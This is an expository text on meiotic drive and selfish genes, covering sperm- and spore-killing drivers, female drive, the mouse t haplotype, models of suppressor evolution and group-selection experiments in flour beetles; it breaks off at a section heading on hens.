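The genes in an organism could compete for places in its eggs and sperm, much as workers in an insect colony compete to produce males. Meiosis, the kind of cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally prevents this by giving both versions of a gene an equal chance of reaching each offspring. A few gene variants, called drivers, still reach more than half of a carrier's offspring.

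### How meiosis shares out the genes

Most animal and plant cells contain two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Before meiosis, a cell copies every chromosome. The two members of each pair then line up and exchange segments, which biologists call recombination. The cell then divides twice. The first division separates the members of each pair, and the second separates each chromosome from its copy, leaving four cells with one set of chromosomes each. In male animals all four become sperm, while in females one becomes the egg and the others, called polar bodies, usually break down.

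In fair meiosis, each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from each pair at random. If a mouse has two versions of a gene and ten offspring, each version reaches five of them on average. If one version helps the mouse find food, so that it has twelve offspring, that version reaches six on average. It can gain only by increasing the mouse's number of offspring or by helping relatives that carry copies of it. *Selfish migrants*, a paper on drive in mice, notes that most genetic elements spread by making their carrier fitter, which aligns their interests with the organism's. Fair meiosis thus has the same effect as dividing offspring equally among the members of a group.

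Genes also change partners in every generation. Two genes on different chromosomes have a 50% chance of passing to the same offspring, so they stay together for ten generations only about once in 1,000 times. A variant therefore gains little from helping a few of its current partners and harming the rest. Genes close together on one chromosome separate much less often, so they can gain more by helping each other at the expense of the rest. According to *Mendel's First Law*, the theorist Ilan Eshel showed that selection can favour a gene that biases meiosis towards a neighbour on its own chromosome, but acts against unlinked genes that cause the same bias.

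Most genes also have no effect on which developing sperm succeed, because the sperm are too alike. *Genetically-biased fertilization in APOBEC1 complementation factor (A1cf) mutant mice* describes the bridges that connect the four cells produced by a meiosis and let them share proteins and RNA. A sperm cell therefore works largely with molecules made from both versions of its father's genes, including the versions it did not inherit. But some molecules stay in the cell that made them, and drivers can exploit the resulting differences between sperm.

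Transmission seems to be very fair in humans. Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, examined 41,189 sperm from 25 donors and found results consistent with the expected equal transmission. Their method would miss a driver that leaves rival sperm alive but unable to swim properly, as one does in mice. Still, *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* reports that no one has definitively identified a driver of this general kind in people.

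### Killing sperm or spores that lack the driver

*Segregation Distorter* (SD), a group of linked genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, kills sperm by targeting *Responder*, a stretch of repeated DNA on the same chromosome pair. The main driver is a shortened duplicate of a gene that helps move molecules in and out of the cell nucleus. Sperm with several hundred or more *Responder* repeats fail to pack their DNA properly and die, while sperm with fewer than about 100 survive. SD chromosomes have only about 20, so sperm that carry them survive.

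How the driver causes this damage is still unclear. But *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting the duplicate gene from one SD chromosome reduced that chromosome's transmission from nearly 100% to 54%.

Other drivers don't need a target. In fission yeast, the gene *wtf4* makes both a poison and an antidote. The poison reaches all four spores from a meiosis, but the antidote stays in the spores that inherit the gene. Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues put *wtf4* into a strain that lacked this version of the gene (*wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*, 2017). When only one parent had it, 96% of the surviving spores inherited it, but only 54% of all spores appeared to be alive, compared with 96% when neither parent had it. When both parents had it, every spore had the antidote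 and survival was normal.

To confirm the mechanism, Nuckolls and colleagues disabled one product at a time. A version that made only the antidote killed no spores and protected its carriers from the poison. A version that made only the poison left 14% of spores alive, and spores that inherited it died slightly more often than those that didn't.

### Moving into the egg

Drivers can also exploit the fact that only one product of a female meiosis becomes an egg. According to Clark and Akera (2021), in *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive*, this requires that only some of the products survive, that the two chromosomes differ, and that the egg side of the dividing cell differ physically from the other side. Without that physical difference, a chromosome that moved unusually fast would be as likely to end up in a polar body as in the egg.

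Female meiosis in maize produces a row of four cells, and only the bottom one leads to an egg. A variant called *abnormal chromosome 10* (Ab10) has large blocks of repeated DNA, known as knobs, and genes for two motor proteins. These proteins pull the knobs towards the ends of the cell faster than the rest of the chromosomes move.

Ab10's advantage depends on recombination. If the paired chromosomes have exchanged segments between the knob and the chromosome's usual attachment point, each of the two cells from the first division contains one copy with the knob and one without. The second division then pulls the copies with knobs into the outer cells of the row, including the bottom one. Without this exchange, according to *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize*, Ab10 has only the usual 50% chance of reaching the bottom cell.

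The centromere, where a chromosome attaches to the fibres that pull it, can itself be a driver. In some crosses between mouse strains, one centromere in a pair has 6–10 times as many copies of a repeated sequence as the other. The larger centromere attracts more of the proteins that loosen its attachment to the fibres. The fibres on the polar-body side are less stable, so a large centromere facing that side tends to detach and reattach on the egg side.

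| Driver | Species | Method | Transmission from carriers with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Mal, an African form of SD | Fruit fly | Kills sperm with the target | About 99%, males only |
| *t* haplotype | House mouse | Disables other sperm | 90–100%, males only |
| *wtf4* | Fission yeast | Poisons spores without the antidote | 93–96% of surviving spores |
| Ab10 | Maize | Moves towards the egg | 70–83%, females only |
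| Large centromere | House mouse | Turns towards the egg | Faces the egg in 62% of cases |

### When a driver can spread

In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) derive a simple condition for the spread of a dominant driver, which has its full effect with a single copy. Carriers have 1 − *c* times as many offspring as other individuals. A carrier with one copy passes the driver to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, where *t* is 0 under fair meiosis and 1 if every offspring inherits the driver.

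While the driver is rare, almost no individual has two copies. A carrier then passes it to (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*)/2 offspring, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary gene in an ordinary individual. The driver spreads if (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*) is greater than 1, which rearranges to

*c* < *t*(1 − *c*).

The left side is what the driver loses because its carriers have fewer offspring, and the right side is what it gains from biased transmission. Solving for *c* gives *c* < *t*/(1 + *t*). At *t* = 0.9, the driver reaches 95% of a carrier's offspring and can spread as long as *c* is below 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

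Most of the drivers in the table above work in only one sex. If the cost still falls equally on both, the maximum is lower, because the driver has no advantage when the other sex transmits it:

| Share of offspring that inherit the driver | Maximum cost, drive in both sexes | Maximum cost, drive in one sex |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 9% |
| 75% | 33% | 20% |
| 83% | 40% | 25% |
| 95% | 47% | 31% |
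| 100% | 50% | 33% |

In Scott and West's model, two copies of a driver reduce fitness no more than one, and any driver that can spread when rare eventually replaces the ordinary version. A driver with *t* = 0.9 that reduces its carriers' fitness by 40% would therefore leave the whole population with 40% lower fitness. It would also lose its advantage, because a driver has an advantage only when there is a rival version to displace. This requirement has no obvious counterpart in the training of a single neural network.

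The condition also shows why killing can be a weak strategy. In the *wtf4* experiment, about 54 of every 100 spores survived and 96% of the survivors carried the driver, so it was in about 52 living spores. An ordinary gene would have been in 48. The driver hardly increased its own numbers and gained mainly by removing its rivals, which has little effect on a large population until the driver is common. Killing sperm can work better because males usually make far more than they need, but it can still greatly reduce the number of offspring. In laboratory crosses reported in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025), SD males averaged 104 offspring, compared with 225 when another gene blocked the killing.

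A driver doesn't benefit from the harm it does to its carrier. Scott and West point out that selection on SD itself would favour a version that killed rival sperm while harming the fly less. A driver and the rest of the genome conflict over transmission, but in most other respects they depend on the same body.

### Why some drivers disappear and others persist

Chance eliminates many new drivers while they are still rare. Those that survive can have very different histories, and Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, attribute the differences to the strength of drive, its costs and the evolution of resistance. Some drivers spread through a whole population and then decay, because mutations that disable a driver no longer put it at a disadvantage once no competing variant remains. Others stop spreading because suppressors evolve. The *Paris*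 driver, on the X chromosome of the fly *Drosophila simulans*, spread from southeast Africa as far as Egypt in about two decades, and suppressors followed only years later.

A driver on the X chromosome can destroy its population. If it kills all sperm that carry a Y chromosome, males with the driver have only daughters, and the population may run out of males.

Many drivers persist at low or moderate frequencies because two copies are much more harmful than one. As a driver becomes more common, more individuals inherit it from both parents, and the harm eventually cancels the gain from biased transmission. Maize plants with two copies of Ab10, for example, produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. Brady and Dawe (2025) found Ab10 in only 6.32% of plants in samples from 5,331 traditional maize varieties (*Genetic and environmental influences on the distributions of three chromosomal drive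 haplotypes*).

The extra harm often results from the way the driver holds its parts together. An SD chromosome needs both the killer gene and a resistant version of the target. If recombination puts the killer on a chromosome with a sensitive target, that chromosome destroys its own sperm. Selection therefore favours changes that prevent recombination between the parts, such as inversions, in which a segment of the chromosome is reversed. SD-Mal has two overlapping inversions. *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* (Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that chromosomes with both the killer gene and the inversions were passed to at least 96% of offspring. Chromosomes with the killer gene but not the inversions were passed to about 51%, after correction for differences in survival.

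Without selection, recombination would halve the association between the two in about 28 generations, or less than three years. Flies from Zambia still tend to have both or neither, so selection must be keeping them together. SD-Mal has recently spread across Africa, where it is now the most common form of SD.

Without recombination, natural selection cannot easily separate harmful mutations from the driver, so they accumulate over time. Many have little effect while the other chromosome supplies a working copy of the damaged gene. A fly with two driving chromosomes may have no working copy, and most SD-Mal chromosomes are lethal in such flies. The inversions that strengthen drive therefore also help to stop the driver from taking over. SD as a whole remains below 5% in most populations. Harmful mutations are not the only reason, since most of the fly strains that Chang and colleagues tested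 carry suppressors.

Females of many species mate with several males, whose sperm then compete. A male that has lost half his sperm to a driver is at a disadvantage in this competition, even if he has enough left to fertilise a female that mates only with him.

Both restraints act on SR, an X-chromosome driver in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes SR as more than a million years old. Males that carry it have no fertile sons. SR makes up about 30% of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border, becomes rarer further north and is absent from Canada, a pattern that has hardly changed in 80 years. Females mate with more males in the north, where SR is rare. Females with two copies of SR have fewer than half as many offspring as other females.

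In models, these two factors together can hold SR at a stable frequency, though multiple mating alone cannot. But the two factors don't explain how SR has lasted a million years. Harmful mutations should gradually have weakened it. Suppressors have also had ample time to evolve, yet researchers have found none. Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have accumulated so many enhancers of drive that it is now very difficult to suppress. This remains speculation because no one has yet identified the genes involved.

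A driver can also persist if new copies of it appear elsewhere in the genome, where they can again spread by displacing rival alleles. This is partly why the *wtf* genes have existed for more than 100 million years.

### The *t* haplotype in house mice

The *t* haplotype, a version of about a third of mouse chromosome 17, combines most of these features. *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* puts its age at around 3 million years. Inversions keep together at least four genes that damage sperm and one that protects against the damage. The products of the damaging genes disturb a protein that controls the tail in all the sperm. The protective product appears late in sperm development and stays in the cells that made it, so it partly restores swimming only in sperm that carry the *t* haplotype.

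As a result, a male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his offspring, while a female with one copy passes it to the usual 50%. In many forms of the haplotype, embryos with two copies die. If both parents carry one copy, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of their embryos should inherit two, and their litters are in fact about 40% smaller.

These numbers are enough to predict how common the *t* haplotype should be if females mated with only one male. Let *y* be the share of adults that carry it. It is then in 0.9*y* of successful sperm and 0.5*y* of eggs. A fraction 0.45*y*² of embryos get two copies and die, and 1.4*y* − 0.9*y*² get one. The share of carriers among the survivors is

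(1.4*y* − 0.9*y*²)/(1 − 0.45*y*²),

which equals *y* when *y* is two thirds. At that point, drive and early death balance, and a fifth of all embryos die.

Carriers are much rarer than this in the wild, where they make up 0 to about 30% of mice. Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, looked for the reason in a closely monitored population. Over four and a half years, carriers made up 11.8% of 3,126 newborns, and their share was falling. In 47% of 682 litters, the young had more than one father. A female that mates with several males can, by chance, have a litter with a single father, so they estimated that multiple mating preceded 61% of litters.

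In laboratory trials, a carrier male that competes with an ordinary male fathers only 11.3% of the young, which is 0.226 times the expected half. If 39% of litters involve no competition and 61% involve one ordinary rival, a carrier has 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.226 = 0.53 times as many offspring as an ordinary male. Because his transmission is biased, each of these offspring is 1.8 times as likely to inherit the *t* haplotype as an ordinary gene. Multiplying 0.53 by 1.8 gives 0.95, so the haplotype does slightly worse than an ordinary gene through males and no better through females, and should slowly disappear.

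In the researchers' model, the *t* haplotype dies out if females mate with several males in more than 58% of cases. The estimated rate of 61% is too close to that threshold to make extinction certain, especially as the threshold's uncertainty range is 52% to 74%. But multiple mating can clearly account for most of the gap between 66% and 11.8%. The field data also support this explanation. Carriers did as well as other males when they had no competitors, but lost more offspring when they did.

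Females would gain by avoiding carriers' sperm, yet Manser and colleagues found no sign that selection was increasing multiple mating. Genes seemed to explain almost none of the differences between females in how often they mated with several males. Multiple mating was more common when the population was dense, so the *t* haplotype may survive by spreading in sparser populations. Carriers also left this population more often than other mice, which could take the haplotype to places where it faces less competition.

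### Other rules of inheritance

Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. An element on one chromosome normally reaches half of its carrier's offspring. If it inserts a copy into a different chromosome pair, three quarters of the offspring inherit at least one copy, so the element can spread even if it harms them slightly. Barbara McClintock discovered such elements in maize, where they broke chromosomes and caused mutations. They make up the largest part of many genomes, and although most are parasitic, some have acquired essential functions. The *P* element entered *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species and spread through it within the past 100 years. In the fungus *Podospora*, two spore-killing genes sit inside a giant transposable element, which lets them move to a new site and drive again.

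Clark and Akera use nuclear and mitochondrial genes as an example of conflict between genes that are inherited differently. Suppose a plant produces ten seeds of its own and fathers ten more through its pollen. A nuclear gene reaches half of the 20 seeds, while the mitochondria, which usually pass only through the mother, reach just the plant's own ten. If a mitochondrial gene stops pollen production and the plant uses the saved resources to make two more seeds, the mitochondria reach 12 seeds instead of ten, but the nuclear gene reaches only six. Male sterility can therefore benefit mitochondria while greatly reducing the success of nearly every other gene in the plant.

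Imprinted genes behave differently depending on which parent supplied them. When a female mouse has young by several males, the gene copy that an embryo inherited from its mother has a 50% chance of being in any half-sibling, but the copy from its father is no more likely to be there than in an unrelated mouse. Selection on the father's copy therefore favours taking more food from the mother, even if half-siblings get less. In mice, the growth-promoting gene *Igf2* is active mainly in the copy from the father. *Igf2r*, whose product removes the growth factor made by *Igf2*, is active mainly in the copy from the mother. If all of a female's offspring had the same father, both copies would be equally likely to occur in siblings, and this conflict would disappear.

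## How the rest of the genome suppresses selfish genes

A selfish gene harms most of the other genes in an organism. A gene on another chromosome reaches half of a male fly's offspring whether or not *Segregation Distorter* (SD) kills rival sperm, but the killing may leave the fly with fewer offspring. In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that selection should favour suppressors of a selfish gene almost anywhere else in the genome. He compared the genome to a parliament, and later wrote that the majority "will combine against any member which pursues its selfish advantage" (quoted in *Mendel's First Law*).

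The "parliament of genes" is a metaphor, since genes don't vote or coordinate. Each suppressor spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants than non-carriers do. The majority matters because it has more places where a suppressing mutation can arise.

Leigh worked out the argument for genes that distort the sex ratio. Suppose a driver on the X chromosome has left a population with three females for every male. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has three times as many offspring as the average female. A gene on an ordinary chromosome gains by blocking the driver, because males that carry it have sons again. Genes on the X chromosome don't gain this way, because fathers don't pass their X to their sons.

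### When a suppressor spreads

Theories that assume animals maximise their own reproduction predict sex ratios well, even though biologists have found many genes that distort those ratios. To explain this, Scott and West modelled "trait distorters", genes that increase their own transmission by moving a trait away from the value that is best for the individual.

The strength of a distorter, *k*, is how far it moves the trait. A stronger distorter has a larger transmission bias, *t*, but its carriers also lose a larger fraction of their offspring, *c*. Like other drivers, it spreads when *c* < *t*(1 − *c*).

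A suppressor then arises on another chromosome. It acts only in individuals that carry the distorter, where it restores the trait and fair transmission at a cost *c*ₛ. Once the distorter has spread through the population, individuals without the suppressor have 1 − *c* times the normal number of offspring, and individuals with it have 1 − *c*ₛ times that number. The suppressor therefore spreads when

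*c*ₛ < *c*.

In one illustration, Scott and West set *c*ₛ to 0.15, *c* to 0.9*k*^1.5 and *t* to 0.87*k*. The costs *c*ₛ and *c* are equal when *k* is about 0.30.

| Strength (*k*) | Cost of distortion (*c*) | Gain from biased transmission, *t*(1 − *c*) | Outcome | Lasting distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 8.5% | Distorter spreads, suppressor does not | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 16.0% | Distorter spreads, suppressor does not | 0.2 |
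| 0.3 | 14.8% | 22.2% | Distorter spreads, suppressor just fails to | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 22.8% | 26.9% | Distorter spreads, then suppressor does | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31.8% | 29.7% | Distorter cannot spread | 0 |

When *k* is 0.4, the suppressor removes the distorter's transmission advantage. Suppression still reduces the fitness of individuals with both genes, so selection eliminates the distorter. The suppressor remains in part of the population, but with no distorter to act on, it no longer reduces fitness. If the suppressor is always active, it spreads to every individual instead. The distorter then has no effect and can persist undetected.

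In this illustration, the worst distortion that can last reduces an organism's offspring by nearly 15%, almost as much as suppression would. In the model, suppression therefore protects organisms well only if it causes little loss of offspring itself. Scott and West argue that it usually causes little. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, the suppressor *Nmy* destroys the RNA made by a sex-ratio driver called *Dox* before the cell can turn it into protein. Scott and West infer from this mechanism that suppression causes a negligible loss of offspring, which is plausible but is not a measurement.

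Scott and West found the same pattern in models of three conflicts, which involved an X-chromosome driver, an imprinted gene that affects helping, and a gene on a plasmid (a small piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another). In that last model, the plasmid gene makes a bacterium produce more of a substance that benefits its neighbours than is best for the cell.

### Why distorters tend to grow stronger

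A weak distorter may escape suppression, but it can evolve to become stronger. A mutation that makes it slightly stronger spreads as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra loss of fitness in its carriers. Selection therefore pushes the distorter's strength, *k*, towards the level at which a further small increase would bring no net gain. That level depends only on the immediate effects on transmission and fitness, so the distorter can evolve past the point at which suppressors begin to spread.

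Scott and West simulated this in a population of 2,000 individuals, with *t* = *k*, *c* = *k*/2 and full suppression reducing fitness by 0.1. Selection favours suppression once *k* exceeds 0.2, but selection on the distorter alone favours increasing *k* up to its maximum of 1. Distorters and suppressors both became stronger at first, and then the distorters disappeared.

With the values in the table, however, the target is 0.301, just below the suppression threshold of 0.303, so a distorter that evolved in small steps would stop just short of provoking suppression. If suppression reduced fitness by 10% instead of 15%, the threshold would fall to 0.23 and the distorter would evolve past it. A large mutation could also overshoot the target. Scott and West's calculation assumes that the stronger of an individual's two copies determines the trait. If the copies' effects are averaged instead,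 the target rises to about 0.59, well into the range where suppressors spread. Distorters thus tend to bring about their own suppression, but this isn't certain when suppression greatly reduces fitness.

### Average distortion over a long period

A suppressor can't spread until a mutation produces it. To allow for the delay, Scott and West divided the genome into a "cabal", Leigh's term for the genes that would benefit from a particular distortion, and the remaining genes. An X-chromosome cabal, for example, includes every gene on the X, because all of them reach more offspring if a male has more daughters.

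Let *θ* be the cabal's share of the genome's genes and *γ* the total number of genes. In each generation, a gene in the cabal has a probability *ρ*D of producing a new distorter, and a gene outside it has a probability *ρ*S of producing the matching suppressor. A distorter then arises every 1/(*θγρ*D) generations, and its suppressor follows after 1/((1 − *θ*)*γρ*S) generations. Dividing the delay by the interval between distorters gives the fraction of time for which the trait is distorted. Multiplying this fraction by *k* gives the average distortion:

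*kθρ*D/((1 − *θ*)*ρ*S).

If *θ* is 0.04, *k* is 0.6 and the two mutation rates are equal, the average is 0.6 × 0.04/0.96 = 0.025. The number of genes cancels out because a larger genome produces distorters and suppressors faster by the same factor. The formula assumes that each gene spreads quickly compared with the time until the next one arises, and that distorters strong enough to provoke suppression arise one at a time.

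Distortion can be severe for long periods even when its average level is low. Scott and West's numerical example has a million genes and mutation rates of 10⁻¹¹. With *θ* at 0.04, a distorter would arise every 2.5 million generations and go unsuppressed for about 104,000. If *c* is *k*/2, as in their example, the population would lose 30% of its offspring for most of the unsuppressed period.

Scott and West estimated *θ* for three real cabals by counting genes:

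| Cabal | Distortion it would favour | Share of genes (*θ*) | Average distortion if *k* = 0.6 and mutation rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster* | More sons | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Human X chromosomes and genes outside the nucleus, in females | More daughters | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Plasmids of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* | More production of shared substances | 0.036 | 0.022 |

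These estimates treat every gene as equally likely to produce a distorter or a suppressor. A small group of selfish genes could be harder to suppress than its size suggests if its genes controlled the trait directly, or if few genes in the rest of the genome affected the distorter.

SD falls outside this model because it gains by killing rival sperm, not by shifting a trait of the fly in a particular direction. No group of genes benefits from the harm to the fly the way all X-linked genes benefit from extra daughters. A sperm killer could also arise on any chromosome, so there is no fixed cabal to count. SD's suppressors therefore support Leigh's general argument but don't test Scott and West's formula.

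### Evidence from flies

Sex-ratio drivers provide a more direct test. In most species known to have a driver on the X chromosome, researchers have found suppressors on both the Y and ordinary chromosomes. Scott and West also note that stronger distortion is associated with stronger suppression across populations of *D. simulans*. In experiments on this species and *D. mediopunctata*, suppression evolved in populations that carried an X-chromosome driver. A suppressor of another type of sex-ratio distorter went from rare to universal in about five generations.

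The model predicts the correlation in *D. simulans*, but the correlation could also arise if drivers and suppressors have coexisted for longer in some places than in others. The evolution experiments are better evidence because suppression appeared while a driver was present. Crosses between fly species also support the theory, since some produce abnormal sex ratios by separating drivers from the suppressors that had hidden them. Because suppressors hide drivers, counts of drivers within species probably miss many.

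Chang and colleagues looked for suppressors of SD in 90 inbred strains of *D. melanogaster* from North Carolina. They crossed each strain with flies carrying an SD chromosome that reaches all of a male's offspring when nothing suppresses it. They counted a strain as having a suppressor if SD reached less than 90% of the offspring.

SD had little effect in two strains, probably because they had too few copies of the repeated DNA it targets. Of the other 88 strains, 74 (84%) reduced drive. The study's abstract gives a lower figure, 52 of 90. When the males' X chromosome came from the SD stock, which has no X-linked suppressors, 51 strains (58%) still reduced drive. Those strains must have suppressors on other chromosomes or a less sensitive target. Comparing the two sets of crosses showed that 46 strains had suppressors on the X chromosome. None appeared to have one on the Y.

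To locate the suppressor on one strain's X chromosome, Chang and colleagues then recombined that chromosome with an ordinary X. Of 239 recombinant chromosomes, 54% suppressed SD, close to the 50% expected if a single gene was responsible. They narrowed the gene's position to a region of 88 genes. No DNA variant that marked this region was present in more than half of the other strains with strong X-linked suppressors, so the population must contain several different suppressors.

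Flies could also escape SD by losing the repeated sequence it targets, but the strains averaged about 950 to 1,800 copies, depending on the counting method. Losing the repeats may itself reduce fitness, and suppressors let flies resist SD without losing them.

This survey is strong evidence that suppressors help keep SD rare in North America, but it can't show how much of that rarity they cause. *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter* reports harmful effects of SD that would limit it even without suppressors. In some crosses, parents with SD produced less fit offspring, whether or not the offspring inherited it. SD carriers also sometimes had a biased ratio of sons to daughters. Including these effects in a model helped explain why SD is rarer than earlier theory predicted.

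It is also unclear whether the suppressors evolved in response to SD. They are common in Texas populations that lack SD, though not in Japan. Disrupting any one of many genes can change the strength of drive, so some suppressors may have been present before SD arrived or spread for other reasons.

### A suppressor that benefits from the killing

Leigh's argument suggests that suppressors gain by reducing the harm to the organism. A suppressor in fission yeast also gains by protecting only the spores that inherit it. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes *wtf13*, a driver that makes a poison and an antidote much as *wtf4* does, and a related gene, *wtf18-2*, that makes only an antidote. The *wtf18-2* antidote also works against the *wtf13* poison, and it becomes concentrated in the spores that inherit *wtf18-2*.

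To confirm this, Bravo Núñez and colleagues bred yeast with one copy of each gene and examined 406 surviving spores. Spores with neither gene were one-eighth as common as spores with both, but the two kinds should have been equally common if the suppressor protected every spore. The suppressor was in 73.4% of the survivors and the driver was in 72.7%, compared with 87% for the driver when the suppressor was absent.

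The suppressor therefore reduces the driver's advantage but gains from the deaths that the driver still causes. If the driver disappeared, *wtf18-2* would return to ordinary 50% transmission. In another cross, the two genes occupied the same position on opposite chromosomes, and drive stopped completely. Every spore inherited one gene or the other, so all had an antidote and fertility returned to normal.

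The suppressor arose by chance in a laboratory strain, probably when part of *wtf13* was copied into the related gene *wtf18*. The end of the suppressor protein is identical to the end of the *wtf13* protein, and small changes there can stop the suppressor from working. The fly suppressors *Nmy* and *Tmy* also originated as copies of *Dox*, the driver they suppress. Because suppressors can evolve from copied driver DNA, they may evolve more easily than Scott and West's independent mutation rates imply.

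### Suppressors close to the driver

Genes near a driver on the same chromosome are a small minority, but they can be under stronger selection to suppress it. Carl Veller's *Mendel's First Law* models a driver that reaches a fraction (1 + *δ*)/2 of the offspring of individuals with one copy. A single copy does no harm, but two copies reduce fitness by *s*. Without suppression, the driver settles at a frequency of *p* = *δ*/*s*.

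A suppressor that arises right beside the ordinary version of the gene stays with it for many generations, so it almost never ends up in an individual with two copies of the driver. It avoids the fitness loss in those individuals, which lowers the population's average fitness by *p*²*s*. If the suppressor arises beside the driver instead, the pair reduces fitness as the driver does but lacks its transmission advantage, and almost certainly dies out.

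A suppressor on another chromosome can arise with or without the driver, but its advantage is weaker. Because it makes transmission fair, it is inherited together with the driver slightly less often, so the offspring that carry it are slightly fitter on average. This gives it an advantage of about 2*p*²(1 − *p*)*δs*.

Most new mutations, even beneficial ones, disappear by chance while they are still rare. On average, a suppressor on another chromosome is about 2*δ* times as likely to survive this stage as one beside the driver. The suppressor beside the driver is therefore more likely to survive when *δ* is below one half, which means the driver reaches less than 75% of offspring. If *δ* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.1, a new suppressor has about a 2.5% chance of surviving beside the driver and a 0.25% chance on another chromosome.

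The rest of the genome can still suppress a driver because it has more sites where suppressors can arise. If chromosomes are equally long and never exchange segments, most of the suppressors that succeed come from chromosomes other than the driver's when the genome has more than 1 + 1/(2*δ*) chromosomes. That means at least 12 chromosomes when *δ* is 0.05, but only two for a driver that reaches 95% of offspring.

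If suppression itself reduces fitness, unlinked suppressors are the least likely to spread because their advantage is already small. In the same example, the driver reduces the population's average fitness by 2.5%. A suppressor that reduces its carriers' fitness by 1% could spread beside the driver, but not on another chromosome, where its advantage is only about 0.1%. Scott and West's condition, that suppression must do less harm than the driver, would wrongly predict that it could spread in either place. In their model, a suppressor immediately spares its carrier all the harm of distortion, whereas in Veller's the harm falls on later offspring that inherit two drivers. Real suppressors may benefit both carriers and later offspring. SD's suppressors, for example, can also increase a male's fertility directly.

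Leigh's argument still holds, because most suppression of strong drivers should come from unlinked genes in species with several chromosomes. Suppression of weak drivers, however, may come mostly from the nearest genes. Frequent drive can also favour more general defences, such as changes to recombination or to meiosis itself, which hinder many drivers at once.

### Where suppression fails

In the earlier example with *θ* at 0.04 and *k* at 0.6, average distortion was 0.025. If suppressors arose ten times less often than distorters, the average would be 0.25, and the trait would be distorted about 42% of the time. Some suppressors may be hard to evolve because they have to match one particular driver. A driver may also escape an existing suppressor. In *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026) link the complex genetic structure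 of SR, an ancient X-chromosome driver of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* with no known suppressors, to a history of suppression and escape. If they are right, the lack of suppression today is not evidence that suppressors of SR never evolved.

Large cabals are a problem even if suppressors arise readily. With equal mutation rates, the formula gives an average distortion of *k*/9 when a tenth of the genome benefits, but of *k* when half of it does. At that point, new distorters arise as fast as suppressors can remove old ones, several may be present together, and the formula no longer holds exactly. In Scott and West's simulations, distortion was greater than the formula predicts if each distorter needed its own suppressor and interfered little with the others. It was lower if suppressors also worked against distorters they had not evolved to suppress. Scott and West note that known cabals are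 much too small for these details to matter.

Conflict can also harm an organism through traits that seem unrelated to it. In *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, Rautiala and Gardner (2023) represent an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Two parties, such as two sets of genes, have different optimal points in this space. When the organism lies on the line between these optima, any mutation that moves it closer to one moves it further from the other, and the conflict is most intense. Away from the line, some mutations benefit both parties.

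A mutation usually affects several traits, so one that helps a party in a conflict over one trait can also worsen another trait in which both parties have the same interest. Rautiala and Gardner call this "para-maladaptation". It is much less severe in modular organisms, where each mutation affects fewer traits. They suggest that modularity has therefore made major transitions easier.

At the extreme, internal conflict might break up a whole that evolution had put together. Patten calls this a "major reversion" in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, which proposes two measures of individuality. Fitness unity reflects how much harm internal conflicts could do, and trait unity reflects how far the parts differ in the strategies that would be best for them. A whole can have high fitness unity but low trait unity, because its genes may favour very different values of a trait that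 has little effect on survival or reproduction.

A reversion may be complete, as when a multicellular lineage returns to living as single cells, or partial, as when the body holds together but its traits are compromises between parts with different interests. Scott and West's results suggest that small cabals will rarely cause a reversion. It is more likely where suppression lowers fitness or is slow to evolve, or where the parts with a shared interest in distortion make up a large fraction of the whole. Patten notes that theorists have paid little attention to the possibility, so there is no good estimate yet of how often internal conflict, rather than a change in the environment, has caused a whole to break up.

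## Experiments that select whole groups

Natural groups differ in relatedness, size, how they begin and how often they die out, so it is hard to tell which difference led their members to cooperate. Experimenters can set these conditions. They keep many groups, score each one as a whole, and let the successful ones found new groups.

### Flour beetles

Michael Wade ran the first experiments that selected whole groups in the 1970s, using the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. In *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* (1977), he started each population with 16 adults and counted it after 37 days. In one set of 48 populations, he founded the next round from the largest populations, and in another set from the smallest. In a control set, every population founded one successor, so he imposed no selection between populations.

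Over nine rounds, the control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selection among the beetles within each population had evidently favoured traits that keep a population small, such as eating one another's eggs and pupae. The sets of populations that Wade selected by size diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200%.

A response to group selection requires heritable differences between groups. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* reports genetic variation of this kind in two species of flour beetle, in both population size and the rate at which beetles leave.

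Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, later reviewed the laboratory experiments on group selection. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he concluded that selection between groups had an effect in every experiment, even when selection within groups opposed it. These results are good evidence that groups can respond to selection, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in nature, because the experimenter decides how strongly to select.

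### Hens bred by the cage

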